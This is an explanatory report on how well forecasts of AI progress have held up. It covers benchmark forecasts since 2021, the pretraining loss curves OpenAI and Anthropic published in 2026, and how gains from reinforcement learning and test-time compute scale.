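### Forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low on both language tests. Chinchilla scored about ten points above their MMLU forecast for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%.

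The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a language model with further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The 2021 paper that introduced MATH had predicted that, on the trends of the time, enlarging models would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Minerva did need something besides scale, but the remedy was much easier to find than the paper had suggested.

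Steinhardt scored the second year's forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The forecasters he had paid had again predicted far too little progress. In the summer of 2022, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. By June 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, according to its technical report. The public forecasting site Metaculus did much better, and so did Steinhardt, who had begun to publish his own predictions. The results fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU and the 41st for MATH.

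He also checked his reasoning. He had correctly expected scale to bring most of the gain on MMLU. On MATH, where the best score rose to 69.6%, he thought a good part of the improvement came from training GPT-4 to write out its solutions step by step. He was an expert forecaster writing less than four months after the Chinchilla paper, but he mistakenly estimated the benefit of larger models while holding their training data constant, forgetting that developers would increase both.

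In the first round of another tournament, held in 2022, experienced general forecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. A model passed that level a year early. Most of the forecasters had not taken Minerva into account.

### Claims that scaling had stalled

By 2024, press reports said that pretraining had hit a wall. More than a year after GPT-4, no model was clearly much better. Epoch AI's explanation in early 2025 was that nobody had yet released a much larger model. Companies had reasons to wait, since better algorithms would make the same run more productive a year later, and a cluster costs about ten times as much as a single training run on it. A similar lull had followed GPT-3. The flat period was therefore weak evidence about what a tenfold increase in compute would do.

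GPT-4.5 provided a test in February 2025. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article published at GPT-5's release, counts it among a series of incremental models and notes that OpenAI later scrapped it. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 7.4 ECI points above GPT-4o, almost exactly what GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3.5 with a similar increase in compute. It disappointed because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.3 two months earlier, five points above GPT-4.5, without a larger pretraining run.

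People made the same complaint about GPT-5 in August 2025. The forecaster Peter Wildeford judged the model a small step in intelligence, and in *GPT-5* he found that its gain on the FrontierMath benchmark was in line with the existing trend. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blamed the disappointment on expectations raised by GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 supports that view. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second jump was nearly as large, but users saw it in smaller steps. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, while the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and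 the typical leader has lasted seven weeks. Users now compare a new model with one that is only a few weeks old.

GPT-5 also fits poorly with the generational argument. GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which used only about ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was nearly the same size as GPT-4's over GPT-3, with a much smaller increase in compute. Progress continued despite claims that it had stalled, but the latest leap did not come from the far larger pretraining run that others had expected.

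### The forecasts for 2025

Two sets of forecasts from around the start of 2025 gave checkable figures. One came from a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, and the other from Epoch AI's article, which argued from compute. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency every five months, a tenfold increase in compute would equal about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave more than two years' worth of progress by December. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the survey medians and the results.

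| Measure | Best score at the start | Survey median | Epoch AI's forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 90% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | – | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 75% | 40.7% |
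| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | – | $30.4 billion |

The survey's forecasts were fairly accurate on average, with errors in both directions. Most respondents expected very rapid progress, and half thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but revenue still grew 4.8-fold in the year from the correct figure of $6.4 billion. Respondents who expected human-level AI soonest were no more accurate on the benchmarks than the rest.

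Both of Epoch AI's benchmark forecasts were too high, and the one for FrontierMath was much too early. The article had predicted the fastest progress in mathematics and programming, and slower progress on long agentic tasks. But the large surprises in the survey were in cybersecurity and computer use, where a model has to carry out a series of actions.

The article's broad prediction was more accurate. Epoch AI had expected a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the best ECI score rose by about 12 points between o1 and the end of the year, compared with 7 for the earlier jump. But the much larger models it expected had only partly arrived. Grok 4 used more compute than the article had assumed, while GPT-5, which scored higher, used less than its predecessor.

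## Comparing forecasts with recent models: published loss curves and gains after pretraining

For years, outsiders could compare forecasts with leading models' benchmark scores but rarely with their loss, which companies mostly kept secret. OpenAI published a loss curve for its models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published one on 4 December. OpenAI's loss changed little between 2023 and late 2025, although its models became far more capable. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but general ability scores kept rising at roughly their earlier pace. Anyone predicting ability from OpenAI's loss alone would have expected too little progress before 2026 and a sudden acceleration from then on.

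### OpenAI's loss curve

The curve covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures that Pachocki gave. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the loss if it is a natural logarithm averaged over tokens. A model that gave every correct token the probability in the last column would have that loss.

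| Point on the curve | Loss | Perplexity | Probability per correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

All of these losses are well below 1.69 and 1.82, the two estimates of Chinchilla's irreducible loss. They are consistent with those estimates because code is more predictable than ordinary text and the tokenizers differ. For the same reasons, OpenAI's figures can't be used in Chinchilla's formula.

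The last row is a forecast, and Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. But the forecast specifies a loss without specifying the abilities that would come with it, so it will be hard to score. OpenAI identified the figure of 0.76 after a model had reached it, a weakness it shares with the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found for exam questions.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till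 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

OpenAI's forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. A fall in the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the earlier one.

In the slow part of the curve, the loss dropped once, with GPT-4, and then stayed nearly level instead of falling steadily. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and GPT-4 was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a much larger model. This pattern fits what is known about OpenAI's compute in those years.

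### Whether the break in 2026 is real

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. There are three specific concerns, which would distort the curve in different ways.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95 = 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is as large as two years of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected change could therefore make the improvement between GPT-4 and 2025 look smaller than it was. It could not produce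 a fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

If newer models train on a larger share of code, their loss on code falls faster than their loss on other text, and the later part of the curve exaggerates the general improvement. The researcher Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three results correlated strongly. This suggests that code is an acceptable stand-in for other text. However, each of the three was a mix of several datasets, while OpenAI's test text comes from a single source, and the correlation between single datasets was sometimes weaker.

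OpenAI also acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out text. Random noise is probably a minor problem, since every model was tested on the same passages and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. A more likely problem is that a small sample from one company's code is unrepresentative. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test, Paloma, to avoid relying on one collection of text. It measures how well a model predicts 546 separate kinds of English and code. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing its losses on a similarly varied set of texts.

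Even if the break is real, its cause is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that mostly public information explains it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods and the company kept adding chips. The break coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used its spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for a run of three or four months.

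gw does not claim to have proved this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. If it is right, the steep slope comes from a backlog and should flatten once OpenAI has used the backlog up. If OpenAI's research has become permanently faster, for instance because AI now does more of it, the slope could last. The two explanations fit the 2026 data equally well. They differ about 2027.

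### What the curve leaves out about compute

OpenAI plots loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. The company did not disclose how much compute each model used or the lowest loss achievable on its code. Without those figures, the same fall in loss can correspond to very different increases in compute.

A rough calculation with the corrected Chinchilla constants, under which excess loss falls as C^(−0.178), shows how wide the range is. The table gives the increase in effective compute needed for each fall in loss, under three possible floors for the loss on OpenAI's code. The exponent for code could differ from the one for Chinchilla's text, so the figures are only illustrative.

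| Assumed floor | From 0.91 (GPT-4) to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 13-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.6 | 41-fold | 14-fold |

If the floor is 0.3, one year of fourfold growth in compute would be more than enough to reach 0.70, but if it is 0.6, two years would be just enough without better methods. Readers therefore can't use OpenAI's chart to test the compute exponent from the Chinchilla study. They could if the company added each model's training compute, and the test would be better if it also included the smaller runs it uses to make its own forecasts.

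### Models with the same loss and different abilities

The chart is more useful for studying how loss relates to ability, because ability scores for the same models are public. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125.8 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5.2, an ECI of 154.7. The two base models have similar losses, but the finished systems are about 29 points apart.

In earlier comparisons, scores rose by 7 to 8 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, a 29-point gain would have taken a pretraining run 4,000 to 14,000 times larger. The comparison favours GPT-5.2 Pro somewhat, since it reasons at length before answering and GPT-4 did not. But users care about the finished system, and the loss did not indicate this difference.

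GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are another pair with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2. GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out before GPT-5.5, scores 157.9, so GPT-5.5 probably scores at least 20 points higher than GPT-4.5.

These pairs show that loss is a good guide to ability only while everything after pretraining stays much the same. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was trained to reason at length, and GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about as much as its extra compute would suggest. But the later stages of training changed between 2023 and late 2025, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the change to reasoning models.

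### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, he supported sharing such data but argued that much of what makes a model capable doesn't show up in its loss. His main evidence is that large-scale reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own models produced large gains, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss.

This is partly true by definition, because the published losses are for base models and so can't reflect any improvement from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's observation still matters for forecasts because it means that a stage of training these losses don't measure has become one of the largest sources of progress.

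Anthropic's loss curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That would fit gw's account, since a company that had kept improving its pretraining would have had a smaller backlog of improvements to make.

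The levels of the two curves cannot be compared, because the companies used different test texts. Comparing slopes is also risky, because the same drop in loss is a larger share of the remaining reducible loss on a text that has little of it left. The companies could solve both problems by measuring their models' loss per byte on the same text.

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on limits to their models' loss. The proposal relies more on loss as a measure of ability than a research chart does. Kaplan objects that developers could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In Ivanov's extreme example of gaming, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that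 a model is weak if its developer has a reason to make the loss high.

### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

The pairs of OpenAI models give a rough idea of how much ability can grow without a fall in loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) estimates this more systematically. Anyone can download open-weight models, so Ivanov could measure the loss of the base models of 19 reasoning systems on the same text. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, and the measurements did not depend on the tokenizer.

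Ivanov then fitted a simple formula:

ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

Here a, b and c are constants, and c is the expected difference in score between two models that have the same loss but came out a year apart. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

Over the same period, the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing gives

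6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress in open models would therefore have continued with no fall in loss, while the other half came along with better pretraining. Ivanov concludes that capping the loss could slow progress to about half its speed at most. The result barely changed when he measured the loss on code, on web text or on the miscellaneous collection.

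OpenAI's results suggest that factors other than loss account for a larger share of the gains than Ivanov estimated. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the score rose by about 10.5 points a year while the loss barely changed. One likely reason for the difference is that every model in Ivanov's sample could already reason at length, so his estimate leaves out the gain from introducing that ability, while the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 Pro includes it.

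The estimate has other limits. It uses the release date as a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including training aimed at the benchmarks. Developers of open models can also train on answers written by stronger closed models, which gives them a source of progress that the leading companies lack. Using models from only one developer could change the result considerably, although 52% stayed within the margins of error. Ivanov also doubts that the past rate would hold under a real cap, since companies would put all their effort into the remaining ways of improving models.

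### Why ability sped up in 2024 and loss in 2026

Ability scores also accelerated, but almost two years before the acceleration in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI also looked at a combined index of mathematics tests and at WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, to see how general the change was. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, because the horizon grows exponentially and would seem to accelerate even if its growth rate were constant. WeirdML showed no acceleration. If reinforcement learning caused the change, we would expect an uneven pattern across subjects, because it works best where a program can check the answer.

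Progress also sped up at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist compared each company's best scores in a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores followed their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it then overtook OpenAI.

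Some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that it was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If the agents are the cause, progress could speed up again as they improve. A company makes the switch to large-scale reinforcement learning only once, so nostalgebraist's explanation gives no reason to expect further acceleration after it. The two jumps were similar in size, which supports nostalgebraist's reading, but one jump per company is weak evidence.

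Neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. The MCI appears in the capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Three of the same researchers offered a possible explanation in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They think models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict the next one. On both indices, a model can write as much as it needs before it answers, so progress in using those tokens can raise its score while the base model's loss hardly changes.

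A made-up example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose an index rises by 16 points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points come from lower loss and 14 from better reasoning. In the second, 9 come from lower loss and 7 from better reasoning. The index rises in a straight line even though the contribution from loss has more than quadrupled.

For this explanation to hold, gains from reasoning must slow down just as gains from pretraining speed up. That would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated, but it is less strange if a company with a fixed number of chips and researchers moves some of them from post-training back to pretraining. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note and has not yet measured the two contributions separately.

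The indices may also be too imprecise to show a recent change. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 152.2 to 161.4. The width of that interval equals more than six months of progress at the current rate of 16.6 points a year. A moderate acceleration that began in February 2026 could still be hard to see in November.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining scaling laws do not predict the gains from reinforcement learning, so a forecaster needs separate evidence on how those gains grow with compute. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program or another model checks the attempts, and training makes the tokens in the successful ones more probable. Over many problems, this strengthens habits such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake.

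A model learns far less from each token in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Pretraining corrects the model's prediction at every token. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens produces a single pass-or-fail mark, which carries at most one bit of information.

Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed sometimes, so that there are successful attempts to reinforce. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a set of 16 attempts includes a success only 15% of the time. If it solves the problem in 10% of attempts, the set includes a success 81% of the time. A better base model therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive, and some of the benefit of OpenAI's lower losses may appear only after post-training.

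Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with compute in this stage. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. They tracked the share of held-out problems a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved before this training, and A is the ceiling the share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how quickly the share rises toward A.

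Suppose a model initially solves 30% of the problems, has a ceiling of 60%, and gets halfway to that ceiling after 5,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It solves 45% at 5,000 GPU-hours, 57% at 50,000 and just under 60% at 500,000. The first tenfold increase adds 12 points and the next adds about 2. Pretraining loss also has a floor, but models approach it far more slowly.

Many of the choices that developers debate, such as how to average the training signal over tokens, mostly changed how fast the model learned and had little effect on its performance ceiling. Larger models had higher ceilings, as did models allowed to write longer solutions, although the latter learned more slowly at first. A method that performs better in a short run can therefore perform worse in a long one, and the fitted ceiling helps developers notice this early.

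The curve predicted well over short extrapolations. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, they extended a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to about 45,000. These runs were extrapolated by factors of about two and three, while pretraining loss has been extrapolated by factors of hundreds or thousands. The test problems also resembled the training problems, so the curve does not measure how well the skill carries over to other work.

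*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of sizes, from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Error fell as a power law of compute. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but that advantage levelled off as the models grew. Khatri's curve has a ceiling and a power law doesn't, so the two would predict different results for much longer runs. Nobody has published a run of a leading model long enough to test which prediction is right.

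The fast gains of 2024 and 2025 may have depended on how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase makes the two stages equal and raises the total by 82%. A third would make the total 5.5 times as large. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow much faster than the company's total compute until the two stages are about equal, and then only about as fast as the total. On this argument, the acceleration that began in 2024 made some progress come sooner but did not permanently raise the rate of progress, unless methods keep improving.

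### What longer reasoning adds

A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers, either by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing among them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that writing out reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Reasoning can help a model work out a sum, but much of the loss comes from choices that reasoning cannot predict, such as which of two equally natural words an author used. Loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will gain from thinking longer.

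For repeated attempts there is a fairly well-tested law. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let models try each problem up to thousands of times and counted the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. With k attempts, this share roughly followed

−log(share solved) = a × k^(−b)

This is the same transformation that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. A curve through those two points gives b = 0.21, which implies that the model would need about 24,000 attempts to reach 80%.

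The power law needs explaining, because the chance of failing a single problem falls much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

which is exponential. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The average covers easy and hard problems, and after many attempts only the very hard ones remain. If the number of problems with success rate p grows as p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate is proportional to

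∫ p^(b−1) × e^(−pk) dp ∝ k^(−b)

So the exponent depends on the test as much as on the model, because it varies with how many nearly impossible problems the test contains. A forecaster cannot use an exponent measured on one benchmark to predict results on another.

The gain is also useful only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt, such as tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics. When Brown's team instead chose answers by majority vote or with a model trained to judge them, performance stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

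Evidence on single long chains of reasoning comes mostly from companies' charts. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show accuracy on a mathematics competition rising nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute is used for reinforcement learning or for answering. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the two slopes. Raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times the compute in answering, but would take about 10,000 times the compute in reinforcement learning. These figures suggest that much of the value of reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to use longer answers well. Neither trend can continue for long, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the slopes will be different on harder tests.

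More compute at run time can replace a larger model in some cases. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that, with total compute held equal, a small model with extra run-time compute could beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, a larger model was the better use of compute. Gains from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts also depend on the model having some chance of success at the start.

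Users pay for run-time compute with every answer, so a score that depends on using more of it may not reflect progress that most of them can afford. Ord has argued that much recent progress is of this kind. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite. A comment on that post suggests comparing how fast models' cost per METR task doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If models' cost per task grows no faster than the length of the tasks, it won't rise as a fraction of what a person would be paid for the same work, and companies can keep paying it. If it grows faster, models will eventually become too expensive for the trend in the time horizon to continue, whatever happens to the loss.
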